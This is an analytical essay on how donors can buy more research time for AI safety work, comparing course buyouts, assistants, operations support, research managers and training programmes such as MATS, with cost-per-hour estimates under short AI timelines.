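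On a short timeline, the wait for a course buyout is a bigger problem than its price. UNC Hussman wants professors to discuss a buyout a full academic year ahead if possible, though its example dates fall about eight months before the semester starts. The formal request is due at least five weeks before students begin registering for courses. At Syracuse University, the department must first confirm that students can still finish their degrees on time, and the money must be available when the semester begins.

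A donor who makes an offer in December 2026 will probably be too late for the spring semester, so the professor would get the time starting in late August 2027. If the yearly chance that it becomes too late to help (h) is 25%, this nine-month wait reduces the value of those hours by 19%. If h is 10%, the reduction is 8%.

At Syracuse, donors can't speed up a buyout by sending the money straight to the professor, because the university doesn't let professors pay for buyouts with their own money or with fellowships paid to them directly. The university may also add overheads. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has a general policy of paying universities no more than 10% for overheads. At that rate, a $12,000 buyout would require a $13,200 grant.

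Some universities also limit how much teaching a professor can give up. Wayne State normally lets professors give up one course a year. Syracuse allows two, and a professor who wants to stop teaching for a whole year must get the provost's permission and cover 80% of a year's salary plus benefits.

### What happened to Steve Petersen's $12,000?

Steve Petersen is a philosopher who works on the theoretical foundations of AI alignment, including a mathematical account of abstraction. He wanted $12,000 a semester to be released from teaching a course. He had previously received $20,815.20 from the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2022, according to *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fund recorded it as a stipend for research on agency rather than as a teaching buyout.

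Petersen raised the full $12,000 on Manifund from donations of $10,500, $1,000 and $500. Another source then paid for the project, and Petersen told his donors he wouldn't spend their pledges. The money apparently stayed on the site for about a year. In 2026 he gave it to three regrantors and funds, in the same three amounts, and wrote that he'd had no idea it was "sitting in limbo".

So the $12,000 didn't buy any of his time. At h = 25%, leaving it idle for a year cost the equivalent of $3,000, and at h = 10% it cost $1,200. Petersen was right to apply to more than one funder, since he couldn't know who would say yes. But a donor should ask where else the professor has applied, and agree with him on a date for returning the money if he doesn't need it.

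Larger funders have also paid for buyouts. Good Ventures lists a $94,600 grant to Johns Hopkins University, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. It paid for course buyouts so that Professor Anqi Liu could "explore and prepare for AI safety work", and for an AI safety retreat for Liu and her PhD students. The total covers both uses, so the cost of an hour of her time can't be calculated.

Petersen wanted time for alignment research he was already doing, while Liu's grant gave her time to prepare to start. Her freed hours would therefore probably take longer to produce useful results. But a professor who changes direction may bring several PhD students with her, and including them in the retreat was a sensible way to make that more likely.

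PhD students can also need relief from teaching. In October 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Daniel Herrmann $64,000 so he could teach less during his PhD on embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The grant was over five times the price of a semester of Petersen's time, presumably because a PhD student who stops teaching may lose the income he lives on.

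### What does a freed hour cost?

The cost of an extra hour of research is

price / (hours freed × share of those hours that goes to research)

The $12,000 buys research at $80 an hour if Petersen's course takes 150 hours (ten hours a week for 15 weeks) and he spends all of that time on research instead. A new course could easily take 200 hours, while one that a professor has already taught ten times might take only 100.

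| Hours the course would have taken | All go to research | Three-quarters do | Half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $120 | $160 | $240 |
| 150 | $80 | $107 | $160 |
| 200 | $60 | $80 | $120 |

If an hour costs $80, waiting nine months for the semester to start raises its effective price to $99 at h = 25%, or $87 at h = 10%.

Buying out a professor's course isn't an especially cheap way to get research time. A full-time researcher who costs $10,000 a month and works 2,000 hours a year costs $60 an hour. That slightly understates the cost of her research, because she also has to answer email and go to meetings. If only two-thirds of her hours go to research, each research hour costs $90. The main reason to buy out a course is that the professor can do something that the people a donor could hire full-time can't.

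The donor's choice of professor also matters. Myers and colleagues found that professors who publish the most in a year don't always produce the most per hour of research, because some have much more time for it than others. Suppose one professor writes six papers a year with 30 research hours a week, and another writes three with 10 hours a week. The second produces 50% more per hour. If extra hours are as productive as existing ones, the donor should free the second professor, even though she publishes half as many papers.

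Myers and colleagues say the gap between the two measures is especially large for professors outside the tenure track. Unfortunately, some universities don't offer these professors buyouts. UNC Hussman, for example, offers buyouts only to tenured and tenure-track staff.

### Are assistants and household help better value?

Researchers at nonprofits don't teach courses, but they still lose hours to scheduling, expenses and email. Larger organisations have operations staff who do some of this work, while independent researchers usually do it all themselves.

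The Long-Term Future Fund made several grants for assistants in 2022. It gave $78,000 for a personal assistant shared by researchers at two organisations working on AI safety and governance. Another $84,000 paid for a year of executive and research assistance for two researchers concerned with the long-term future, and $50,847 paid for administrative support for the head of a large team. The fund's one-line summaries of these grants don't include figures for hours saved.

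To match the cost of $80 per hour saved, the assistant, who cost $84,000, would have to save each of the two researchers 525 hours a year, or about 11 hours a week, which seems like a lot. If each researcher saves five hours a week for 48 weeks, each hour saved costs $175. The real cost is probably lower, because the assistant also did some research.

An assistant can start much sooner than a buyout, though. The fund's median response time was 29 days, and an assistant doesn't have to wait for a new semester. A shared assistant is also better value for people with only a few hours of work to hand over each week.

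Help at home can be cheaper still. If a cleaner charges $40 an hour and works about as fast as the researcher would, each freed hour costs $40. Even if the researcher rests for half of the freed time, each hour of research costs $80, the same as in the best case for Petersen's course. Paying someone to cook or prepare tax returns can work similarly.

People have also tried to give researchers more energy. One volunteer noticed that a well-known alignment researcher with unusually low stamina had never had several medical tests, and offered to arrange them. A colleague of the researcher accepted at once and offered to pay. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $80,000 for health coaching for people working on AI safety. Others suggested a New York clinic for researchers where membership cost $325 a month, or $3,900 a year. To match the price of $80 an hour, a researcher would have to gain about 49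 useful hours a year from membership.

It's unclear whether donors should pay separately for help with chores. A researcher on a high salary can already afford a cleaner, and if she doesn't have one, she may not want one. For a researcher on a small grant, a slightly larger stipend is usually simpler, because she knows better than the donor which chores interfere with her work.

A supporter with more time than money could offer to do some of a researcher's work himself, such as sorting her email or helping her decide which of her ideas to try first. She may reasonably say no, since giving a stranger access to her email takes time and trust.

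### Who handles the paperwork for academics?

Universities can be slow at buying things and hiring people, even when a research group has the money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that does both for academics whose research fits its mission. In its 2023 call for applications, it offered to buy equipment, software and food, arrange travel, and hire experts to support research. Donors pay for the service, so it is free for the academics.

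In January 2022, BERI sent an anonymous survey to 58 people from its 14 university collaborations to ask how much difference its help had made, and 28 replied. On average, they thought 35% of the projects BERI had helped wouldn't have happened otherwise, and another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own effort. They said BERI had made only 1% of projects slower or harder.

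BERI has a clear interest in these results, and people who like a service are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. If none of the projects of the 30 people who didn't reply depended on BERI, the 35% would fall to about 17%, but that would still be a very good result for help with purchasing and hiring. The averages also give every respondent equal weight, even though some had many more projects than others.

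The survey didn't ask how many hours BERI saved, so these answers can't be turned into a price per hour. The value of speed is easier to estimate. If BERI gets a $200,000 project started three months earlier, the gain is worth about $14,000 at h = 25% and $5,000 at h = 10%, and either amount would pay for a lot of purchasing.

One user who left an organisation could no longer get BERI's help and had to move operations elsewhere. Another complained only that there wasn't more of BERI. That might be a reason to fund BERI, but a donor would need to ask whether it is short of money or of people.

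### Does less teaching lead to more research?

It probably does, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect for such a common practice.

Nur-tegin, Venugopalan and Young (2020), in *Teaching Load and Other Determinants of Research Output Among University Faculty*, measured research by its citations on Google rather than by counting publications. They found that heavier teaching reduces research, and that busy teachers maintain the number of their papers more than the quality. This is encouraging for AI risk work, where one good idea can be worth more than several routine papers.

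*Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020) gives a rough idea of how much freed time goes to research. It compared changes in how scientists used their time and found that a 10% increase in teaching was associated with a 4.6% decrease in research. For someone who teaches 12 hours a week and does research for 20, that means 1.2 more hours of teaching and 0.9 fewer of research. If the same ratio holds when teaching is reduced, about three-quarters of the freed time goes to research, so Petersen's hours would cost $107 each.

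By the same method, only about 40% of the time that professors save on fundraising would go to research. Even so, fundraising is worth reducing because it takes so much time. Seven hours a week for 48 weeks is 336 hours, more than two 150-hour courses. A funder who accepts a two-page application, or renews a good grant without asking for a new one, can free some of that time at no cost.

The evidence is mixed. *Crossing the hurdle* (2013) found that teaching hours, student numbers and thesis supervision didn't affect the odds that a researcher was inactive. But someone like Petersen is already active, so it would be more useful for his donors to know how much more he would do with fewer other duties. The study also found that active researchers who took part in faculty meetings published less than those who didn't.

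It may therefore be better to relieve researchers of administration than of teaching. Myers and colleagues found that administrative duties often jump after a professor gets tenure, and that this can explain much of the fall in research hours that follows. But when a donor pays for a teaching buyout, these duties usually remain. Syracuse, Iowa and Oregon all expect professors who buy out a course to keep doing their service work, such as sitting on committees.

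None of these studies assigned relief from teaching at random. Departments may give more courses to people who publish little, which would link heavier teaching to less research even if relief had no effect. Professors who get buyouts have often just won a grant, so they would probably have published more anyway. Citations build up over years, so they are a poor measure of whether a freed semester would lead to something useful before 2029.

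#### Does finding a replacement use up the time?

For *Buying-out teaching for research*, Smith and Smith (2011) surveyed academics at a regional Australian university who had won research money. Of the 45 who replied, 31 had bought out some teaching, and they had mixed feelings about doing so.

| Opinion of buying out teaching | Share of academics who agreed |
|---|---|
| It lets academics get more research done | 78% |
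| It is difficult to find suitable replacements | 78% |
| Managing the replacements is a lot of work in itself | 60% |
| It harms the quality of teaching | 53% |
| It gives uninterrupted time for research and writing | 27% |

In interviews, several academics used words like "nightmare" to describe keeping up standards. Some had left buyout money unspent because they couldn't find a good enough replacement. Smith and Smith concluded that buyouts reduced workloads only slightly, and that their main benefit almost seemed to be the illusion of a lighter workload.

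This may be weaker evidence against buyouts than it sounds, because the arrangement was quite different from a typical American one. The academics usually had less than $5,000 to spend and most often spent it on marking. They had to find, brief and check the markers themselves. At Iowa, for example, the college can hire someone to teach the whole course. One of the academics' suggestions was to let them hand over whole subjects, including the coordination.

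A donor could therefore pay for a whole course and ask who will find the replacement teacher. If the professor has to spend 30 of the 150 freed hours recruiting and briefing that person, the cost rises from $80 to $100 per hour freed. If she also has to answer the students' complaints, the arrangement may not be worthwhile.

Assistants also take up a researcher's time at first, but they have longer to make up for it. If a researcher spends 40 hours finding and training an assistant who then saves her five hours a week, she breaks even after eight weeks. If the assistant leaves after three months, she has gained little. On a short timeline, it makes sense to look for someone who has already worked for another researcher and needs less training.

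#### Where else might the hours go?

Many professors already do some of their research in the evenings and at weekends. Most of the academics whom Smith and Smith interviewed worked well beyond their official hours and gave up free time, family life or sometimes their health to fit everything in. A professor given one course fewer might therefore start by working shorter hours, not by doing more research.

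A buyout can look less effective in a study of research hours and still be worthwhile. A professor who is close to burning out may do better research in 20 hours than in 25, or stay in the field when she would otherwise have left. A donor can still reasonably ask what she plans to do with the time. A specific plan, such as finishing the second half of a proof with a collaborator who is free in the autumn, is a better answer than "more research".

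Ten free hours scattered across a week in half-hour gaps are also less useful than one free day. Only about a quarter of the Australian academics thought a buyout gave them uninterrupted time. If the professor normally teaches two courses in the autumn, releasing her from both could give her several months without classes, which might well be more than twice as useful as releasing her from one. Syracuse's limit of two courses a year would just allow this, provided she still teaches in the spring.

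#### What do the students lose?

Open Philanthropy has also paid professors to develop and teach courses on subjects such as AI alignment. It offers mid-career academics roughly $30,000–50,000, which they can spend on buyouts from their other courses. It prefers courses that will attract many students, and hopes that grantees will teach them at least three times. Freeing these professors from teaching such courses could easily do more harm than good.

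Suppose an AI safety course has a 10% chance of leading one student into the field who wouldn't otherwise have joined. In the informal survey on AI grantmaking, the median value given for an extra technical researcher was $125,000, so this chance is worth $12,500, slightly more than the price of Petersen's buyout. If the student needs three years to become useful, the chance is worth $5,300 at h = 25% or $9,100 at h = 10%. If a $12,000 buyout means losing the course, adding that loss to the price raises the cost of each hour it frees from $80 to $115 at h = 25% or $141 at h = 10%.

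Donors should buy out courses that have nothing to do with AI risk. Most professors teach one, and an adjunct can often teach a course like introductory logic just as well. The students on that course matter too, even if none of them ever works on AI, so the donor should pay for a good replacement.

### Do researchers still need this help now that AI agents exist?

AI agents can now answer routine email, book travel, fill in expense claims and draft grant reports, and they cost far less than a human assistant. The grants for assistants described above date from 2022, when no AI system could do most of these tasks. Anyone who applies today for $42,000 a year to pay for half of an assistant's time should have to explain which of the assistant's tasks an agent can't do.

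There are still good reasons to employ human assistants when AI agents are available. A university may not allow an agent to sign a contract or approve a payment. Researchers may have confidential work in their inboxes, and an agent that sends the wrong file to the wrong person can waste much more of their time than it saved. Someone also has to set up the agents and check their work. A human assistant who runs agents for ten researchers might be much better value than one who works for two.

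BERI's kind of help is probably harder to replace. A professor who can't hire a contractor through her university needs a separate organisation that can legally hire and pay the contractor, rather than someone to fill in the form faster.

AI can raise the cost of each hour that a buyout frees. If agents help with marking and preparing lectures, a course that used to take 150 hours might take 75. The university still charges $12,000, because its price depends on the professor's salary, so each freed hour now costs $160 instead of $80. A professor who hasn't tried using agents this way should do so before asking a donor for money, because they could free up time this month, without waiting for the autumn.

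Freed hours may also be more valuable than they used to be. A professor who directs a group of AI agents can test in an afternoon an idea that would once have taken a student several weeks, so an afternoon spent on a committee now displaces more research. This is true only while the agents need her judgement about what to test and whether to believe the results. If they soon do better research without her, the semester of free time that a donor paid for will have been of little use.

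## Do managers, operations staff and newly trained people add enough in time?

A supporter can work for researchers instead of taking duties away from them. A manager who makes ten researchers 15% more productive adds the output of 1.5 researchers (10 × 0.15), even if she runs no experiments herself. Other supporters train newcomers or pay someone else to do it. Managers and trainees both take up researchers' time before they give any back, which is a drawback if transformative AI is close.

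### What do managers and operations staff do all week?

The training programme MATS assigns each trainee a research manager and a mentor who is an established researcher. By default, the mentor and trainee meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research, according to *What I like about MATS and Research Management*. The manager helps with everything else, including career plans, disputes with colleagues and sleep.

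In *About my Job*, Cameron, a research manager for MATS in London in 2025, describes spending 30 minutes a week meeting with each trainee and about an hour on follow-up. They go over results, look for flaws in the next experiment, and work out what to ask the mentor. Afterwards, Cameron might comment on a draft paper or sort out a problem with computing power. At that rate, ten trainees take about 15 hours a week. Cameron also managed other managers, ran events and helped look for a new office.

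One good question from a manager can save enough time to justify many meetings. For example, talking a researcher out of a three-week experiment from which she couldn't have learned anything saves about 6% of her year. Cameron found it hard to challenge people like this, but thinks too much support and too little criticism early in a project can send a trainee in the wrong direction.

A chief of staff usually works for one leader. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* explains that some handle the leader's inbox and sit in on most of her meetings, while others take over part of her job, such as a hiring round. Suppose a chief of staff takes over 15 hours of a research director's work each week but needs three hours of briefing from her, so she gains 12 hours. The chief of staff is then a better hire than a researcher who works 40 hours a week only if an hour of the director's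 time is worth more than 3.3 hours of the researcher's. That is plausible if the director decides what twenty people work on, but less so if she runs a group of four.

A chief operating officer or director of operations sets up the systems for hiring, pay and management, and usually leaves payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants. She is most useful to a group that has money it can't yet spend well. Suppose she lets the group hire four researchers six months earlier. Together they do an extra 1.6 years of work on average if the yearly chance that it becomes too late to help (h) is 25%, or 1.8 years if h is 10%. If the group then stops growing, she has to be useful in other ways to justify her salary.

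### How small can the gain be before another researcher is the better hire?

If a manager costs as much as a researcher, she has to add at least one researcher's output. If she manages ten researchers, that means making each of them 10% more productive.

| Researchers managed | Gain needed if both hires cost the same | If the manager costs 1.5 times as much | If both cost the same but the new researcher adds only 0.6 of a researcher's output |
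|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| 20 | 5% | 7.5% | 3% |

A manager who costs 1.5 times as much as a researcher has to make ten researchers 15% more productive just to break even. The last column is for a new researcher who needs a lot of help from colleagues.

After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its trainees and mentors how much difference research management had made. At the median, both groups reported getting 10% more done, and trainees reported gaining ten productive hours, compared with four for mentors.

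These answers don't fit together very well. Ten hours is 2.5% of ten full-time weeks, so a manager would need to look after 40 people to add as many hours as one extra researcher. Both answers could be right if managers mainly made people's existing hours more useful.

Trainees and mentors also put a modest value on the help, with medians of $1,000 and $3,000 respectively. At those values, a manager with ten trainees and three mentors would provide about $19,000 of value, while ten weeks of the manager's time would cost about $23,000 at $10,000 a month. But the trainees' valuations may understate the benefit, because $1,000 was a lot of money to people living on stipends of $4,800 a month, and their research may be worth more to the world than to them.

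These figures are all guesses by people who don't know how their winter would have gone without a manager. The figures make a gain of about 10% believable, at least for trainees, but 15% looks optimistic.

A bad manager can easily make a team less productive. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* describes one who wants written goals every morning, a written report every evening and a slideshow for each weekly meeting. If the goals and the report take ten minutes each and the slides take an hour, every researcher loses nearly 7% of a 40-hour week. A manager of ten researchers would then have to make the team's remaining hours 18% more productive to add as much as an extra researcher would.

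A growing organisation can add this kind of overhead without anyone noticing. One AI safety nonprofit told 80,000 Hours it planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. If coordinating 80 people takes each of them an extra half hour of meetings a week, the organisation loses 40 hours a week, which is one employee's full working week.

If AI agents double everyone's output, the break-even gain stays the same, because the extra researcher's output doubles too. But agents may also change how many people a manager helps. If three researchers directing agents replace a team of ten, the manager has to make each of them 33% more productive to add as much as a fourth researcher would.

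### Are the hardest posts to fill the most valuable?

80,000 Hours says AI safety organisations struggled most to fill the posts of chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations, and senior programme or people manager. It cites two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, but doesn't name the grantmaker, date the surveys or say how many organisations took part.

80,000 Hours' own survey is probably the one in its *Survey results* (2025), which had answers from 38 people running AI safety organisations. They had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Only chief of staff is clearly a management job, so the wider claim about senior managers depends on the grantmaker's survey or on answers that 80,000 Hours left out of its summary.

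In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, also reports shortages of research managers and executives. 80,000 Hours adds that someone who has managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, heard that operations and similar jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. But she warns that much of the published evidence comes from a few sources, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers.

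Even if all these reports are right, they don't show that the jobs do the most good. An organisation can struggle to fill a post because it pays badly, recruits mainly through friends, or wants an unusual mix of skills. For example, a London group that studies the insides of neural networks would find it very hard to hire a Mandarin-speaking chief of staff, but would gain little from the Mandarin. Lack of interest in the work can also make a post hard to fill. One expert told 80,000 Hours that this is why good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers.

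An applicant can use hiring difficulty mostly to judge what will happen if she doesn't take the job. She also needs to know what the job achieves. If a post is worth a fifth of a researcher and would otherwise stay empty, she adds 0.2 of a researcher by filling it. She would add more, 0.4 of a researcher, in an easily filled post worth two researchers if the runner-up would do it 80% as well as she would. To find out what a job achieves, she could ask what the organisation has been unable to do while the post was empty. If nobody can think of anything, the organisation may not need the post.

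### Can an experienced manager help sooner than a new researcher?

AI safety organisations usually want their senior managers to understand AI safety as well as management. 80,000 Hours says this is partly because senior staff make decisions on their leaders' behalf, and partly because busy colleagues don't want to spend time teaching them the basics. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience from a candidate who could, for example, set a budget that makes sense on a short timeline. Zurek finds that employers often have to choose between junior candidates who share their aims and experienced ones who don't.

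Several of the 38 leaders were more encouraging about outsiders' chances. They said an introductory course or a fellowship can give someone who is talented, or who has one to three years of relevant experience, enough background for jobs outside technical research. Both views can be right, because running payroll takes much less background than deciding which projects to drop. Cameron, who spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance before joining MATS, says a deep technical understanding of the trainees' work isn't always necessary.

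Suppose a manager at a growing software company needs three months to learn about the field and get hired, while an engineer needs 18 months to retrain as a researcher. At h = 25%, the manager's work keeps 93% of its value and the engineer's keeps 65%, so the engineer has to be about 1.4 times as useful per year to make up for starting later. At h = 10%, she has to be only about 1.1 times as useful. Retraining therefore still makes sense for someone who would be an unusually talented researcher. The manager's bigger advantage is that she already has experience that organisations lack, while the new researcher will need a lot of somebody else's time.

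Three months may be too optimistic, because experienced applicants are often rejected early for knowing too little about the field. 80,000 Hours suggests part-time consulting as a way into the field. A consultant who spends six weeks fixing a group's hiring process has done something useful even if the group doesn't then offer her a job.

Organisations can also promote junior staff who already understand the work. 80,000 Hours says many do this because they can't find suitable people elsewhere. A junior who does half of her boss's job may be ready sooner than an outsider, but someone still has to do her old job.

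### What does a training programme produce?

MATS is the training programme with the most published results. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and gave each participant housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power. About 75% of participants continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS reports that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field.

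Many newly trained people start safety work quickly. MATS followed up 36 people who had continued their research after a 2024 programme and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Another 22% were doing some safety work. A third were doing independent research, which often means living on grants, so fewer had jobs at organisations than the headline figure suggests.

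Some of these people would have entered the field anyway. When the winter 2023–24 trainees arrived, 24% said they would otherwise have been doing alignment research on their own, and 13% said with a mentor. If all 37% would have stayed in the field without MATS, and 80% of all trainees end up there, MATS brought in only 43% of its trainees. It may still have helped that 37% start sooner. Some earlier graduates quoted in a MATS survey thought the program had saved them more than six months.

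Training also takes time from people who could be doing research. A 30-minute meeting every week for 12 weeks takes six hours of a mentor's time, and a year's extension at the same rate adds 26 hours. Mentors also choose between applicants and read drafts, so these figures are minimums. At Cameron's 90 minutes a week, the research manager spends 18 hours on each trainee over the 12 weeks, three times the mentor's meeting time. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said taking another trainee would slow down their own projects.

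How long a donation for training takes to help depends mainly on how quickly the trainee finds useful work. Suppose a donor gives money in December 2026 for a place on a programme that starts in June 2027.

| When the trainee becomes useful | Delay | Share of value kept, h = 10% | Share kept, h = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the 12 weeks | 9 months | 92% | 81% |
| Five months later, after finding a job | 14 months | 88% | 71% |
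| After a 12-month extension | 21 months | 83% | 60% |
| After a five-year doctorate instead | 5 years 9 months | 55% | 19% |

A short programme is therefore reasonable even at h = 25%, and much better than a doctorate started at the same time. Some trainees also do useful research during the programme, which shortens the delay further.

#### How much supervision can a newcomer need and still be useful?

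A newcomer still needs help after he is hired. Suppose he works 40 hours a week, and an hour of a senior researcher's time is worth five of his. If he takes three of her hours each week, he adds the equivalent of 25 hours of his own work. If he takes eight, he adds nothing on net until he can work more independently.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that technical organisations have too few senior people to supervise the juniors who want to join. Quality falls when each senior researcher takes on too many juniors, which explains why organisations are so choosy. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said they most wanted people who could lead work independently and start quickly.

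AI agents are making it harder for junior staff to be useful. The MATS interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, because experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools and are better at spotting bad output. Trainees may still be very useful if they have learned to choose good experiments, rather than mainly how to code them.

### Is there still time to build the field?

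Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting interested. She is responding to the usual view that building the field suits longer timelines. She thinks short timelines are a stronger argument against work with high-school students.

Bergal argues that a person who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field can nearly double her lifetime impact. This argument holds up surprisingly well on a short timeline. Suppose she spends a year recruiting and training someone instead of doing her own research, and both then work until it is too late to help. The year is well spent if the recruit is at least a third as productive as she is at h = 25%, or a ninth as productive at h = 10%. If there was a 50% chance that the recruit would have joined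 anyway, both thresholds double. But if she knows that exactly two years remain, she gives up one year of her own work to gain one year of the recruit's, so he has to be as productive as she is.

She also has to find someone who will join. In a 2023 survey, Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. Of these respondents, 25% named university groups, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. This is good evidence that such programmes can change careers, but it doesn't show how many people went through them and never joined the field. Some of the programmes also helped to find the respondents.

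The success stories have the same problem. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023, and then started Apollo Research, which he says "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". One founder like him could justify training many less successful people, but Bergal chose him as an example because he had succeeded.

There may also be too few jobs for everyone now in training. Zurek reports that 2,000–2,500 people were due to finish research fellowships in 2026. If they found full-time work in AI safety at MATS's rate of 80%, at least 1,600 people would join the field in one year. One forum commenter estimated that the whole field had 1,400 people. Even if that estimate is much too low, the field would probably struggle to supervise so many newcomers. Zurek doubts that other programmes match MATS's rate, especially short or remote ones.

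Few advertised AI safety jobs are open to people early in their careers. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June, of which only 6%, about four jobs, were open to them, while 46% had senior titles. The count leaves out frontier AI companies and jobs that were never advertised, but another thousand trainees would not solve these organisations' shortage.

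A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that about half the people who started on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from work outside technical research, such as helping people understand the risks. The first commenter agreed that the worry applied much less to policy and communications.

With transformative AI perhaps a few years away, the best people to train are those who need the least training. An experienced engineer who needs 12 weeks with a mentor, or a company manager who needs to learn how the field works, could be useful in 2027. A new university group makes more sense for someone who expects transformative AI in the 2030s, unless its members are ready to start work much sooner.

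Hiring for urgent work also helps build the field. Forethought points out that direct work aimed at short timelines creates a research community that can turn to other problems if transformative AI takes longer to arrive. A donor who pays for a good research manager this year might therefore get some of the benefits of a training programme, since the researchers the manager helps could be the mentors the field is short of in 2030.
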